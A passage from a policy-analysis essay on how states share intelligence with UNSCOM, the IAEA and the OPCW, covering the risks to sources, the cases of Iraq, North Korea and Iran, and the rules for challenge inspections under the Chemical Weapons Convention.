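They were too confident that bystanders would notice nothing. UNSCOM's own technical staff noticed radio bursts from the ground whenever a U-2 passed overhead, but could not identify them. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and reported to Tehran that the Americans seemed to be eavesdropping from the United Nations' headquarters in the city. Britain intercepted his message, and in May 1997 its signals intelligence agency asked the NSA for an explanation but apparently did not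 get one. If an Iranian agent could come so close to the truth, Iraq's much larger intelligence service may have done so too.

### Who was telling the truth?

Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying since 1991. In a June 1997 letter, Aziz wrote that the latest inspections relied on fabricated information from "the intelligence sources of some States". According to the Iraq Inquiry, he also called UNSCOM's facilities "a cover" for studying how Iraq protected its leaders, and he singled out Ritter.

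Aziz was largely right about the second point. "We knew a hell of a lot of information about presidential security," Ritter told Lynch, though he added that his team threw away anything about Saddam's personal safety. UNSCOM could not make the Americans discard their copies of that material.

When the first reports appeared in January 1999, the Clinton administration replied that UNSCOM had asked for the equipment and that Security Council resolutions called on states to help it. It argued that if the recordings also covered Saddam's bodyguards, Iraq was to blame for having the same men hide the weapons. A White House aide told TIME that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq". This is a reasonable defence of Shake the Tree, but it does not cover the antennas, which picked up messages between army commanders and their troops. As one inspector told Gellman, UNSCOM had no interest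 in how an Iraqi army corps rotated its soldiers.

The administration's statements also became more careful. On 7 January an official told reporters that the United States had not put people on United Nations teams to act as its agents. By the end of February, spokesmen for four parts of the government would not repeat any categorical denial. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House spokesman said after the March article that no intelligence "gathered to support UNSCOM" had been used to try to change the Iraqi regime. That statement did not cover intelligence the Americans gathered for themselves.

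In December 1998, American and British aircraft struck the headquarters of several organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating, and the home of the official who ran both the concealment and Saddam's security. Lynch could not establish whether the recordings had helped in choosing these targets. Officials told TIME that the recordings contained details of possible targets but had added only moderately to what the United States knew.

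UNSCOM's former leaders both defended their time in office. Ekeus said in 2000 that the listening had been a multinational effort without American leadership. He added that if anyone had organised an undercover operation, it was mainly under his successor, Butler, and was "stupid beyond belief". His 1996 memo is hard to reconcile with this account, since the Americans were already withholding data while he was in charge. Butler said he had never approved help that served one country's purposes. According to close associates, he said privately that if the story about the antennas was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

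Ritter made the most serious allegation. In a book due out that April, he claimed that an inspection team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during an attempted coup in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it. The New York Times, which saw the book before publication, noted that he did not offer proof of all his claims.

The sources had other interests. Ritter had resigned in anger at American policy. Kofi Annan, the United Nations Secretary-General, believed the evidence of eavesdropping was convincing, but some of his advisers admitted to Gellman that he was airing his concerns partly to push Butler out. The contents of Ekeus's memo and the United States' admission that it had installed listening equipment do not depend on trusting any of them. The evidence for the antennas is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials and from documents that Gellman describes but does not reproduce.

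### What happened to UNSCOM

The inspections had ended before the revelations. Iraq banned them in August 1998 and banned monitoring in October, and the inspectors left the country just before the bombing in December. The scandal then made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Butler announced on 4 February 1999 that he would not seek another term. Russia, which already wanted sanctions lifted, called for UNSCOM's abolition.

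In late March, a United Nations panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended monitoring that would be "if anything, more intrusive" than before. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, identifies two safeguards that reflected the spying reports. The panel said that inspectors should be United Nations employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, and that monitoring should be used only to carry out Security Council resolutions. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC.

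When UNMOVIC's inspectors arrived in Baghdad in 2002, their head, Hans Blix, told Reuters he could not rule out spies on his team but would order any intelligence agent off it, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy. The panel's first safeguard is the stronger of the two because it deals with the people who caused the harm, the technicians on loan from the US government who built the relays. UNSCOM's inspectors had already promised to report only to the chairman, but Buchanan agreed with his interviewer that some information would naturally reach their governments anyway, which he called "impossible to police".

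Neither safeguard restricts what a government may tell the inspectors, so UNMOVIC could still accept tips. Buchanan doubted that governments would ever again share secrets as freely as they had with UNSCOM.

### Did the arrangement hide where the information came from?

Aziz's letters suggest that having many possible suppliers did not hide much about the main one. He assumed that foreign intelligence lay behind the inspections, and in October 1997 he named the United States and Britain as the governments working to topple his own. Iraq never thought all the suppliers equally likely, which with forty of them would have meant a 2.5 per cent chance that any one was behind a given tip. It would have been right to suspect the Americans of supplying the early tips.

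States that supplied less intelligence were probably better hidden. Israeli analysts had helped with the recordings since 1996, and proof of this would have been very useful for Iraqi propaganda. Yet the Iraq Inquiry's summaries of the two letters do not mention Israel. This is weak evidence, because summaries leave things out, but it fits the expectation that an inspectorate's name helps a state most when the other side would suspect another country first.

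An informant's safety depends less on hiding which government supplied a tip than on hiding how that government learned the secret. The choice of inspection site can reveal how, whichever government supplied the tip. UNSCOM protected informants mainly through the work of its own analysts and aircraft.

Passing a tip through an inspectorate also increases the number of people who can reveal it. Ritter, Annan's advisers and unnamed American officials revealed far more about UNSCOM's sources of intelligence than any known Iraqi investigation did. By hiding its own antennas in UNSCOM's equipment, the United States endangered a cover that dozens of other governments relied on, and it did so without asking them.

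## Passing intelligence to the International Atomic Energy Agency

UNSCOM dealt with one country and lasted eight years, whereas the IAEA is a permanent body that nearly every government belongs to, usually including the one under suspicion. That government has diplomats in Vienna who read the agency's reports, and it may sit on the 35-member Board of Governors, which decides how to respond to a violation. A state that gives the agency a tip therefore has to trust it to keep secrets from some of its own members.

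### From a tip to a question

The agency's statute asks members to supply any information they think would help it, and forbids its staff to reveal confidential information they learn on the job. In a draft chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson describe how international organisations generally handle such material. A team from a national intelligence service may brief a few senior officials in person, and any papers it leaves behind go into a safe. States that supply intelligence regularly may use a liaison officer or a secure portal. States often share a secret only with a short list of vetted staff.

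One official told Carnegie and Carson that his organisation had built a second computer system for sensitive technical details. Another admitted that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. The system was still useful because it kept most governments out. Carnegie and Carson conclude that leaks from the organisations they studied were rare, though that conclusion rests partly on interviews with officials who had a motive to think well of their own security.

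At the IAEA, the director general and the head of the safeguards department let few people see the intelligence that states pass to the agency, so an inspector can swab a floor without knowing why the agency chose it.

The agency finds it harder to check a tip than to store it. Hibbs (2012) points out in *Intel Inside* that if the agency doubts something in a public database, it can ask the people who run the database, but it cannot question a foreign government's spy. A government that hands over a photograph of a suspicious building will also degrade the image first, which hides how much its satellites can see but makes it harder for the agency to tell whether the picture is authentic.

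The agency can avoid both problems by finding its own evidence. It buys commercial satellite images, which it can show to anyone. Its inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton swabs, because work with uranium or plutonium leaves particles that are too small to see and very hard to clean up. Laboratories can measure the isotopes in a single particle and often tell whether someone has processed the material. If they find something the state has not declared, the agency can ask it to explain the particles without mentioning the tip, though the state may still wonder why the inspectors took samples in that spot.

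### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. The next month it declared that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

Inspectors took swabs and waste samples at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and laboratories in Austria and the United States analysed them. One isotope of plutonium decays steadily into americium. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The samples gave several dates between 1989 and 1991, which meant that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once. The samples could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

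The waste from those batches might have settled that, and American satellite pictures showed what looked like two waste stores at Yongbyon that North Korea had since disguised. Workers had buried one and planted trees over it. They had piled earth around the other, a two-storey building, until only the upper floor showed. When agency officials visited it in September 1992, they saw a one-storey building under military control. Only somebody with photographs from the construction period would have known to ask about a floor below.

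On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then the agency's director general, formally asked for a special inspection of both places. North Korea refused, calling them military sites and objecting that the agency was acting on intelligence from a hostile country. On 22 February the Board looked at the American pictures in a closed session, and three days later it gave North Korea a month to comply. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April, but the special inspection never took place.

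The request did relatively little harm to American intelligence, because North Korea already knew that satellites passed overhead and the pictures put no informant at risk. North Korea learned that the Americans had photographed the building before workers buried the lower floor and had kept the pictures. The obvious lesson was to put up a roof before starting work underneath it.

Other governments besides North Korea could have drawn that lesson. China, Libya, India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam were all on the Board at the time of the closed session. When the Board voted on 1 April, China and Libya opposed the referral and the other four abstained. Libya was later found to have a secret enrichment programme, and Syria built what the agency judged was very likely a secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007. Nothing shows that the pictures helped either country, but once Washington needed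 the Board's votes, it could not choose which members saw them.

### The documents on Iran's alleged weapons work

In July 2005 American officials showed the agency's leaders documents that they said came from an Iranian laptop. The documents described work on a uranium compound, tests of high explosives, and changes to a missile's nose cone that would let it carry a nuclear warhead. By November 2011 more than ten other governments had also given the agency information, and the agency told the Board that it found the information credible overall.

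The suppliers limited what the agency could do with their documents. The agency reported in May 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. It could show Iran some documents and describe others. Iran replied in a 117-page paper that the allegations rested on forgeries, and it complained that it could not answer documents it was not allowed to keep. Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general, urged the suppliers to release the documents.

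Protecting sources is a good reason to limit Iran's access to copies of the documents. A photocopy may carry a handwritten note or a fax header that shows which of several copies leaked, and so whose office it came from. But a forger would also want to keep copies from Iran, because Iran could check them against its own files. Iran could therefore learn little from the limit about whether the documents were genuine, and the limit made the agency's case look weaker to governments that had not seen them.

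The agency again looked for evidence it could vouch for. Some of the material concerned a foreign weapons expert who had worked in Iran, and the agency confirmed his stay through three separate sources, including the man himself. Governments had also reported that in 2000 Iran installed a large steel chamber for explosives tests at Parchin, a military base near Tehran. The agency found commercial satellite pictures consistent with this and identified the building.

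Iran could compare the agency's request for that building in early 2012 with earlier ones. Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in 2005 and had chosen other parts of the base. If the chamber existed, Iran could have inferred in 2005 that nobody had told the agency where it was, and in 2012 that somebody had since told it.

Iran kept inspectors out of the building for more than three years, while satellite pictures showed workers demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and laying asphalt. The interim nuclear agreement of November 2013 did not mention the weapons allegations directly, and the Carnegie Endowment (2014) noted that the agreement left unclear how the agency would work with the governments involved to resolve them. In September 2015 Iranian technicians took samples at the building while the agency monitored them. The samples contained two particles that appeared to be processed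 uranium, too few to prove anything.

In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb until the end of 2003, and that some work took place afterwards. It based this conclusion on all the evidence it had. The Parchin request contributed little to the conclusion, though it had probably revealed more about the underlying intelligence than any other request.

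### The archive and the sites it led to

In January 2018 Israeli agents took half a ton of files on Iran's nuclear weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. The files identified facilities, equipment and activities that the International Atomic Energy Agency had not known about, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a harder line on Iran (FDD 2019).

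Israel had less to protect than those who supplied intelligence in 2005. Iran could see from the empty shelves what was missing, so publishing a document did not reveal that Israel had it. Whoever had told Israel about the warehouse might still be in danger, but the contents of the files did not help Iran identify the source. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed some of the material on television in April 2018.

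Iran knew what was in the stolen files, so it could also tell from the theft which places inspectors might want to see. Netanyahu gave a more specific warning that September, when he told the United Nations General Assembly about another warehouse, in the Turquzabad district of Tehran, and said that Iran had begun to move radioactive material out of it. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, answered that it did not take any information at face value. Iran had months to clear the site before inspectors visited in February 2019, but their samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Iran then had to explain the particles, largely regardless of whether anybody believed Netanyahu.

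Two more sites followed a similar course. The agency began asking Iran about them in the summer of 2019 and requested access in January 2020. Iran refused for seven months, partly because it said the questions were based on Israeli fabrications. Inspectors visited in August and September and found uranium particles at both sites. Satellite pictures suggested that someone had been trying to clean up part of one site since July 2019, about when the agency sent its first questions. The questions may have prompted the cleaning, though Iran had known for more than a year that Israel had the files.

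These requests revealed very little about Israel's sources that Iran did not already know. Iran did learn from them which parts of the archive the agency took seriously. The results gave other governments more reason to believe the rest of Israel's material, because inspectors found uranium at places Israel had pointed to.

### Does better secrecy bring in more intelligence?

The agency received far more intelligence about Iran than it had about North Korea. Carnegie and Carson argue that the agency's growing ability to protect secrets helps explain this kind of change. Even imperfect protection should persuade some states to share intelligence they would otherwise have withheld, because it makes disclosure less harmful to them.

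Carnegie and Carson tested this with new data on intelligence disclosures to the agency and an analysis of all known cases of nuclear proliferation. *Replication Data for: The Disclosure Dilemma* lists files from the CIA's reading room, the US National Archives, the National Security Archive, the Wilson Center and the IAEA. To measure protection, they used a set of reforms that strengthened the agency's handling of intelligence. They report that the reforms led to more intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

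"Led to" is a strong claim for this kind of evidence, because the reforms changed one agency and there is no comparison case without them. Other things also changed as the agency began to look harder for hidden sites after the 1991 Gulf War. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme gave governments a new reason to share what they knew, and the end of the Cold War may have left fewer states wanting a bomb. Either could have produced part of the pattern.

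Most of the listed archives are American, so they probably cover American disclosures better than Israeli or French ones. Recent disclosures are also more likely to still be secret, which would make the increase in sharing look smaller than it was.

The second result needs particular care, because a facility is suspected only if somebody has noticed it. In an early version of the paper, posted in 2017, Carnegie and Carson claimed "fewer nuclear-related transgressions". In the published article and in *Nuclear Proliferation*, a chapter of their 2020 book, they refer only to suspected facilities. The later wording is better, because nobody can count violations that remain hidden. The finding on sharing is easier to believe, and Acton also thinks sharing had become more common by 2014, particularly during the investigation of Iran.

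One drawback Carnegie and Carson acknowledge is that a government with good intelligence decides which violations the agency hears about, and so quietly influences where inspectors look. The agency may have no way of knowing what the government left out. Their companion paper, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argues that governments which enforce the rules also publicise violations selectively, because publicity can make cheating look common and threatening.

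### Objections from Russia and Iran

Hibbs wrote in December 2012, when this influence was already in dispute inside the agency. Its officials had spent a decade moving away from a fixed round of visits to declared plants and towards what they called "information-driven" safeguards, in which they gathered data on a whole country and looked for signs of hidden work. Russian diplomats called the new approach "intelligence-driven" and wanted the member states to approve it formally.

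Russia feared that bad information could give the United States cover to interfere in countries where Russia had allies and interests. Russia was also unhappy about how the agency had handled information on the foreign expert in Iran, a former Soviet weapons scientist, and about being surprised by the disclosure of Fordow. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, went further and accused Western countries of using the agency to get into the national security affairs of developing states.

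A leak that autumn helped the critics. The Associated Press published a graph, allegedly Iranian, that calculated the yield of a nuclear explosion. It said that officials from a country critical of Iran's programme had leaked the graph to strengthen the case against Iran. Hibbs concluded from conversations with people who might know that the agency had probably already seen the graph and argued internally about whether it was genuine. Whoever leaked it, the episode showed how a government can submit a document to the agency in confidence and, if the result disappoints it, give the same document to the press.

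Hibbs still defended the use of intelligence, because states had shown that they would risk violating their agreements and would not pay for enough inspectors to watch every plant. His remedy was careful handling and a director general willing to judge the material. ElBaradei had rejected intelligence in 2003 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear work, while Amano accepted the intelligence on Iran in 2011. These decisions are a fair answer to the charge that the agency believes whatever it receives, but they do not address Russia's worry about selection, because a director general cannot demand intelligence that no government has offered.

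Acton reaches a similar view. He accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the agency and the intelligence services, but he considers it critical to verification and wants it to become more common and less controversial. The Washington Institute's *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2009) proposed giving the agency a full intelligence office of its own. That might have reduced the agency's dependence on a few suppliers, but it would also have confirmed what Soltanieh was saying.

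More secrecy also leaves governments that do not trust the agency's judgement with little to check it against. The National Security Archive's *International Atomic Energy Agency Lacks Transparency, Observers and Researchers Say* (2015) criticised the agency for keeping key documents closed in Vienna even though researchers had found copies in national archives.

### Iran's accusations since June 2025

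In May 2025 Rafael Grossi, the current director general, issued a report critical of Iran, based partly on the uranium particles from the archive investigation. On 12 June the Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations for the first time in almost 20 years. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June.

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman told Grossi that he had made the agency "a partner to this unjust war of aggression", as reported in TRT World's *Iran unleashes fury at IAEA chief*. An Iranian outlet had also published documents, supposedly stolen from Israel, to show that Grossi had worked with the Israelis. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, an article from an Israeli newspaper, found no concrete evidence of this in them. One document was an Israeli request to meet Grossi when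 he chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries, and such meetings are ordinary diplomacy. Grossi said that the stolen material probably concerned Soreq, an Israeli research centre that his agency inspects.

Accusations of bias were later followed by one of leaking. In November 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Grossi was passing sensitive information to Iran's enemies, according to *Eslami Accuses IAEA Chief of Serving Iran’s Adversaries* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah. He spoke after President Trump had twice threatened to strike a site known as Pickaxe Mountain. The article gives no example of such information.

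Iran's enemies could benefit from inspections without a leak. The United States sits on the agency's Board and receives its reports, which cover how much uranium Iran has and where inspectors last saw it. Grossi also said publicly in March 2026 that a new enrichment plant at Isfahan was underground and that inspectors had not visited it. Iran's mission in Vienna warned him about the unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information, according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*. Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the day Israel attacked. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was.

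On 2 July 2025, after the strikes, Iran formally suspended its cooperation with the agency under a law its parliament had passed in late June. Tirone reported for Bloomberg that Iran's nuclear safety regulators had already stopped taking the agency's calls. Inspectors later returned and had made about a dozen visits by late autumn, according to TRT World's *IAEA*, but none to the three bombed sites. Iran said those sites were too dangerous to enter. According to Kurdistan24's *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Nuclear Site Access*, Grossi replied that Iran should let inspectors in to confirm the danger.

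A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June Trump and his vice president said inspectors would return under a new memorandum with Iran, but Iran's foreign ministry denied having agreed to it, according to FDD's *To Police Any New Nuclear Deal, IAEA Access Is Needed* (2026). ABC Color's *Irán acusa al director del OIEA de complicidad* (2026) reported that the Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September and that the foreign ministry called the agency a link in a chain that ran from technical reports to war.

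By 18 November inspectors could visit only the Bushehr power station. Grossi said the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*. The agency's last estimate, for 13 June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Grossi rejected Iran's complaint that he was ignoring its cooperation, saying there was too little of it.

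Iran now also objects to the request's suspected purpose. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the agency probably wanted to inspect the damaged plants to assess how well American weapons had worked. He refused access until the war ended permanently and the United States met Iran's conditions.

The agency has a legal duty to account for the uranium, so it does not need that motive. But Gharibabadi has a point about the effect of an inspection. The Pentagon has claimed that it completely destroyed the plants, while Iran's ambassador to Moscow called the damage insignificant. An inspector who walked through Fordow would learn which claim was closer to the truth. If the agency reported what the inspector found, the governments that bombed the plant would learn whether they had reason to bomb it again.

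## Writing the request: challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A government that gives the IAEA a tip has to wait for the agency to act on it. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. But the request names the government that made it, and the accused government gets a copy.

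Part X of the convention's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure. Rehearsals give the best picture of how it would work. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) describes a workshop in Washington where 28 experts from eight countries, seven of them Western, worked through an invented case in which the United States suspects a chemical complex in a country called D.I.R.E. of making chemical weapons.

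### The timetable

The hours in this table run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry, usually an international airport. They are the latest times the annex allows for an undeclared site.

| Hour | Step |
|---|---|
| Before −12 | The requesting state submits its request, and later the location |
| −12 | The inspected state receives both |
| 0 | The inspectors land and present their mandate |
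| 12 | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
| 36 | The inspectors reach the perimeter and start watching the exits |
| 108 | They enter the site |
| 192 | The inspection ends, after 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it |

The inspected state therefore has up to 120 hours (five days) between learning the location and giving inspectors access. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada, in a chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), cites experts who think this is tolerable because chemical agents leave traces in reaction vessels even after thorough cleaning. That is somewhat reassuring if the tip concerns a production line, but five days is plenty of time to move documents or filled shells.

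Most declared plants have to admit inspectors much sooner, within about 27 hours of the team's landing. A declared plant is also a less surprising choice, so a request to visit one reveals less about the requesting state's intelligence.

### What the request must contain

Before it submits anything, the requesting state may ask the OPCW's director-general whether his staff could act immediately. He then knows that a request may be coming, but not necessarily against whom. The request goes to him and to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member governments, at the same time. It must state:

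- the country to be inspected
- the point of entry
- the size and type of the site
- the suspected violation, with "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion
- the name of the observer the requesting state wants to send

The location is not on the list. The requesting state can withhold it until shortly before the 12-hour deadline. The workshop's participants advised doing so because council members tell their governments what they hear, which makes a leak likely.

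The other items may reveal the location anyway. In the exercise, the American request described a commercial chemical complex of about 700 acres. The Americans did not send the location until about 20 hours later, but a country with few plants that large would recognise the site immediately from the description. The point of entry revealed nothing, because D.I.R.E. had only one international airport. In a larger country, the choice of airport might suggest a region.

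### How much evidence to state

The convention sets no standard of proof. The workshop concluded that the evidence in a request can be far from conclusive and that the requesting state need not reveal its sources.

In the exercise, the United States had three sources. An American paediatrician, recently home from humanitarian work in D.I.R.E., said a worker at the complex had told her that it was making gas weapons. American agencies had intercepted a telephone call in which two plant managers argued about a shortage of chemicals for a defence ministry order. Infrared images showed unusual activity at night. The inspectors' mandate, which they present on arrival, mentioned only "a report by a U.S. citizen and photographs".

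This wording concealed the intercept completely and made the infrared images sound ordinary, but it did little to protect the worker. D.I.R.E. had no diplomatic relations with the United States, so its security service could probably list the few Americans who had worked there recently. The complex employed about 600 people, and few of them could have met an American paediatrician. The Americans would have done better to leave out the citizen and cite only the photographs.

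In its resolution approving the convention, on 24 April 1997, the US Senate also barred the government from giving intelligence to the OPCW until the President certified that the director of central intelligence had procedures in place to protect sources and methods. Under these procedures, officials may release intelligence only after removing anything that could reveal a source and judging that a leak would do no more than minimal damage to national security. The intelligence agencies must jointly approve each release, even of edited intelligence. The director can waive these conditions only case by case, by certifying in writing that vital national security interests are at stake.

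Public evidence avoids most of these problems, and the workshop expected a requesting state to use as much of it as possible. A state can cite a newspaper report about a factory to conceal that an informant was the real reason for the request.

A vague request, however, makes it harder for inspectors to search well, because they need fairly precise information. Workshop participants identified a vague mandate and a dispute over access as the two likely reasons for an inconclusive result. To avoid the first problem, they favoured a request with little detail, followed by a confidential briefing for the inspectors.

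### The council's vote

The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 of the 41, so every absence or abstention helps the inspection go ahead. Neither the requesting nor the inspected state may take part, which has the same effect if either sits on the council. In 2002 many of the representatives were based in Brussels instead of The Hague, and workshop participants doubted that they could all assemble in time with instructions from their capitals.

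This voting rule lets the requesting state disclose little of its evidence, because it does not have to persuade a majority. It may have to explain itself after the inspection, when the council reviews whether it abused its right to request one and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to approve an on-site inspection, whereas a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it. The request must rest on data from the test-ban treaty's own monitoring stations, on technical information from "national technical means", or on both. National technical means are instruments that a state operates itself, such as satellites and seismometers, and the state must have used them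 in line with international law.

Those terms exclude espionage, since an informant's report is not technical information, however accurate it is. This gives informants some protection, because a state that receives a request will first look for the instrument that produced the evidence. But a government whose only evidence comes from an informant cannot make a request until some instrument has recorded a suspicious event. It then has to show enough of the recording to win 30 votes, which may reveal how sensitive its instruments are. The inspection area can cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, so the request need not show that the government knows exactly where the explosion took place.

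### Naming the site and drawing the perimeter

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the requesting state must identify the site as specifically as possible, with coordinates to the nearest second if it can. One second of latitude is about 31 metres, enough to pick out a large building. In the exercise, the Americans supplied the name, address and coordinates of the complex but no map or diagram, and D.I.R.E. did not see the requested perimeter until the inspectors had landed.

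The perimeter must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through a security fence. It must also be a single continuous line. A state that suspects two separate areas therefore has to include the ground between them, which makes it somewhat harder to tell which areas it suspects.

The complex in D.I.R.E. had about 50 structures. As with the forty fertiliser warehouses, a perimeter around all of them would have revealed much less about the requesting state's intelligence than a perimeter around one. But inspectors who stayed together would have had less than two hours for each structure, so a wide perimeter is most useful when the requesting state can tell the inspectors privately where to look first.

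The inspected state may propose a different perimeter, but the new one must contain the whole of the requested one. The workshop suggested that a state might widen the perimeter to keep inspectors farther from sensitive buildings while they wait, or to create more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the inspected state's perimeter becomes final. The state must still let the inspectors inside the requested perimeter by hour 108.

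Jonathan Greengarden, a law student when he wrote *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, expected Syria to respond to a request by proposing a much narrower perimeter, which the annex does not allow. He also suggested preparing several perimeters in advance to save time in the negotiations. If these overlapped, the shared area would show Syria which buildings mattered most to the requesting state.

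### What can leave the site

The inspected state can remove evidence while the two sides negotiate. For the first day or so, it monitors its own exits, an arrangement that the OPCW considered "utterly lacking in credibility", according to Tucker. Once the inspectors arrive, they can film the traffic and examine lorries. They can also take air, soil and waste-water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. But they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. One practice inspection of a commercial plant coincided with a change of shift, when dozens of vehicles left at once. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums, and anyone driving home could have taken incriminating papers with them.

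Before entering, the inspectors have to give the inspected state a plan that names the areas they want to enter. The plan can reveal as much as the original request did. The workshop recommended listing specific buildings for the first day only and describing the rest in general terms.

### Managed access

Inside the perimeter, the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see, an arrangement known as managed access. The inspected state may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons by:

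- removing sensitive papers from offices
- covering equipment and displays
- logging off computers
- limiting sample analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present
- letting inspectors choose only a certain number of buildings or rooms
- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors

The inspected state must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that whatever it has covered up is innocent. It might lift part of a cloth, for example, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may also take account of constitutional limits on searches. These rules are a practical way to meet Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, because they let a state open a military site without revealing everything in it. British officials concluded from their own practice inspections that no building was too sensitive for some form of access.

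The same measures can hide a violation. In the exercise, D.I.R.E. let the inspectors enter five randomly selected rooms in a 15-room laboratory building. If one room had contained evidence, they would have had a one-in-three chance of picking it. They noticed what looked like a high-security area down a corridor, but D.I.R.E. refused to let them see it because they had not drawn its number. Several participants thought that the inspectors should have walked through the whole building before choosing, and that random selection was better suited to a row of identical storage bunkers.

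Sampling has similar limits. The OPCW estimated that a team could analyse at most two soil or wipe samples, three liquid samples and two waste-water samples on site. It also required software that hides part of the results to protect commercial secrets. At the strictest of five settings, the software shows only whether a chemical from the convention's most dangerous category is present, not which one. It does not report unlisted chemicals at all, so a new nerve agent would not show up unless the team sent a sample to an outside laboratory.

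A requesting state that knows these limits can choose a suspicion that inspectors can test. But if its tip concerns an unlisted agent, it must ask for less restricted analysis or outside testing, and either request would suggest to the inspected state that somebody has reported the new agent.

### The observer

No national of the requesting state may serve on the inspection team. The requesting state may send an observer instead if the inspected state agrees, and a refusal goes into the final report. The observer can go to the perimeter with the inspectors, and the team must keep him informed of its findings. Inside the site, he sees only what the inspected state allows. He can recommend next steps, but the team does not have to follow them.

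The observer matters mainly because he can tell the team in confidence what the written request left out, so the request can stay vague. The workshop expected the team to base its search partly on his information and to leave any sensitive intelligence he provided out of its report.

The observer can also reveal intelligence. His profession may show what the requesting state expects to find, since a munitions specialist suggests a different tip from an analytical chemist. The inspected state provides his means of communication and may listen in. If he speaks to the team leader and the inspectors then walk straight to building 14, his hosts can guess what he said. Sending a generalist makes the observer's profession less revealing, and briefing the team well before it acts on the information makes what he said harder to infer. The observer may also come from a third country, but the inspected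 state already knows who made the request.

In one British practice inspection, the person playing the observer had a list of intelligence to collect. His hosts responded by keeping him in a small room for the whole inspection. He then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. The exercise showed why an inspected state might distrust an observer and why confining him might not help the state.

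### Why nobody has asked

No member had triggered a challenge inspection by 24 February 2026 (Stricker 2026, *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program*), although in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year (note in Thakur and Haru). But by 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had all held trial inspections. Their teams had about ten people, while the D.I.R.E. exercise assumed 30.

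Governments have also made accusations that never led to a request for a challenge inspection. In 2000 the United States said Iran had several thousand tons of chemical agent, and it accused Iran again at a conference of the convention's members in 2003. Cuba accused the United States of violations at Guantánamo Bay.

Tucker suggested that Washington may have been reluctant to disclose the intelligence behind its claims about Iran, and Asada lists the same concern. This explanation is plausible, particularly given the Senate's conditions, but it is an outsider's inference. A request can omit the source of the intelligence, so the danger would come mainly from naming a site that only an insider could have identified.

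In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria that they linked to chemical weapons, without requesting a challenge inspection. They fired 76 missiles at one site, the Barzah research centre. The strikes revealed to Syria which sites the three governments suspected at least as clearly as an inspection request would have, so fear of exposing sources does not explain why they did not request one. Greengarden notes that they could also have based a request on thousands of public videos of chemical attacks, but the videos showed the effects of the attacks, not where Syria kept its chemicals.

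Finding nothing was a more serious risk at Barzah. OPCW inspectors had visited the site twice in 2017, under a separate arrangement, and found no listed chemicals or prohibited activity. Syria had more than five weeks to prepare for the first visit, so their findings were weak evidence of innocence. But a third inspection that found nothing would have made it much harder to justify bombing the site.

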